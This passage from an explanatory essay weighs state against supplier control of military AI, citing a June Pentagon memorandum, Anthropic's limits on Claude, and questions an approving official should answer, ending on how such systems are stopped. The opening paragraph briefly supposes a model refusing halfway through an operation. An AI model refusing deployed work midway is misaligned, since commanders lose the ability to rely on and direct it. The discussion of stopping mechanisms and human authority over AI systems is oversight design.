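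The strongest argument for state control is that elected leaders, working within the law, should decide how the country defends itself. A company answers to its owners, and its rules can change with a new chief executive. A commander also cannot plan an operation around a model that might refuse halfway through. The June memorandum reflects this argument. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

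The best case for the supplier starts with its knowledge of the product. Anthropic's engineers have seen where Claude fails, and a company that thinks its product is too unreliable to choose whom to kill has good reason not to sell it for that purpose. "All lawful purposes" is also a weaker limit than it sounds, because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive and no statute bans autonomous weapons. And if one supplier refuses, the state can turn to others. In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*.

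A contract could separate decisions about policy, where the state has the better claim, from judgements about what the model can do reliably, where the supplier does. The supplier would state which uses it had tested and which it considered unsafe, and an official who approved a use against that advice would have to sign for it. A supplier should also be free to decline a contract openly, which is very different from hiding a switch in the software. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer. Congress could settle some of the remaining questions by statute, and those limits would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, whoever won in court.

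### Questions for the approving official

An official who is about to sign for a system should be able to answer these questions in writing:

1. What may the system do without a fresh human decision, where, for how long and against what? "Defensive use" is too vague an answer.
2. How often did it make each kind of mistake, in how many tests, and how many times will the force use it? The Patriot figures show why the last number matters.
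3. How many seconds will the operator have, and what will the operator see that does not come from the system itself?
4. Has the software changed since the tests, and who would notice if it changed again?
5. What did the supplier, the testers and the lawyers advise against, and why is the official going ahead?
6. What would a rival see if the system acted by mistake, and who would call that government?
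7. Who can withdraw the system's authority, and how does the order reach it?

The official needs the most detail on how the system can be stopped. A drone whose radio link is jammed will not receive an order to stop, so its permission should expire unless someone renews it. A defensive battery that switched itself off during an attack could leave a base unprotected, so it might instead fall back to requiring approval for each shot. The June memorandum forbids suppliers to keep a means of disabling a system on their own, so the Pentagon must have one that its own people can operate without the supplier's help. Any operator should be able to use it, but widening the system's authority again should require a new signature. The official should also ask when a unit last practised stopping the system in the field, and how long it took.
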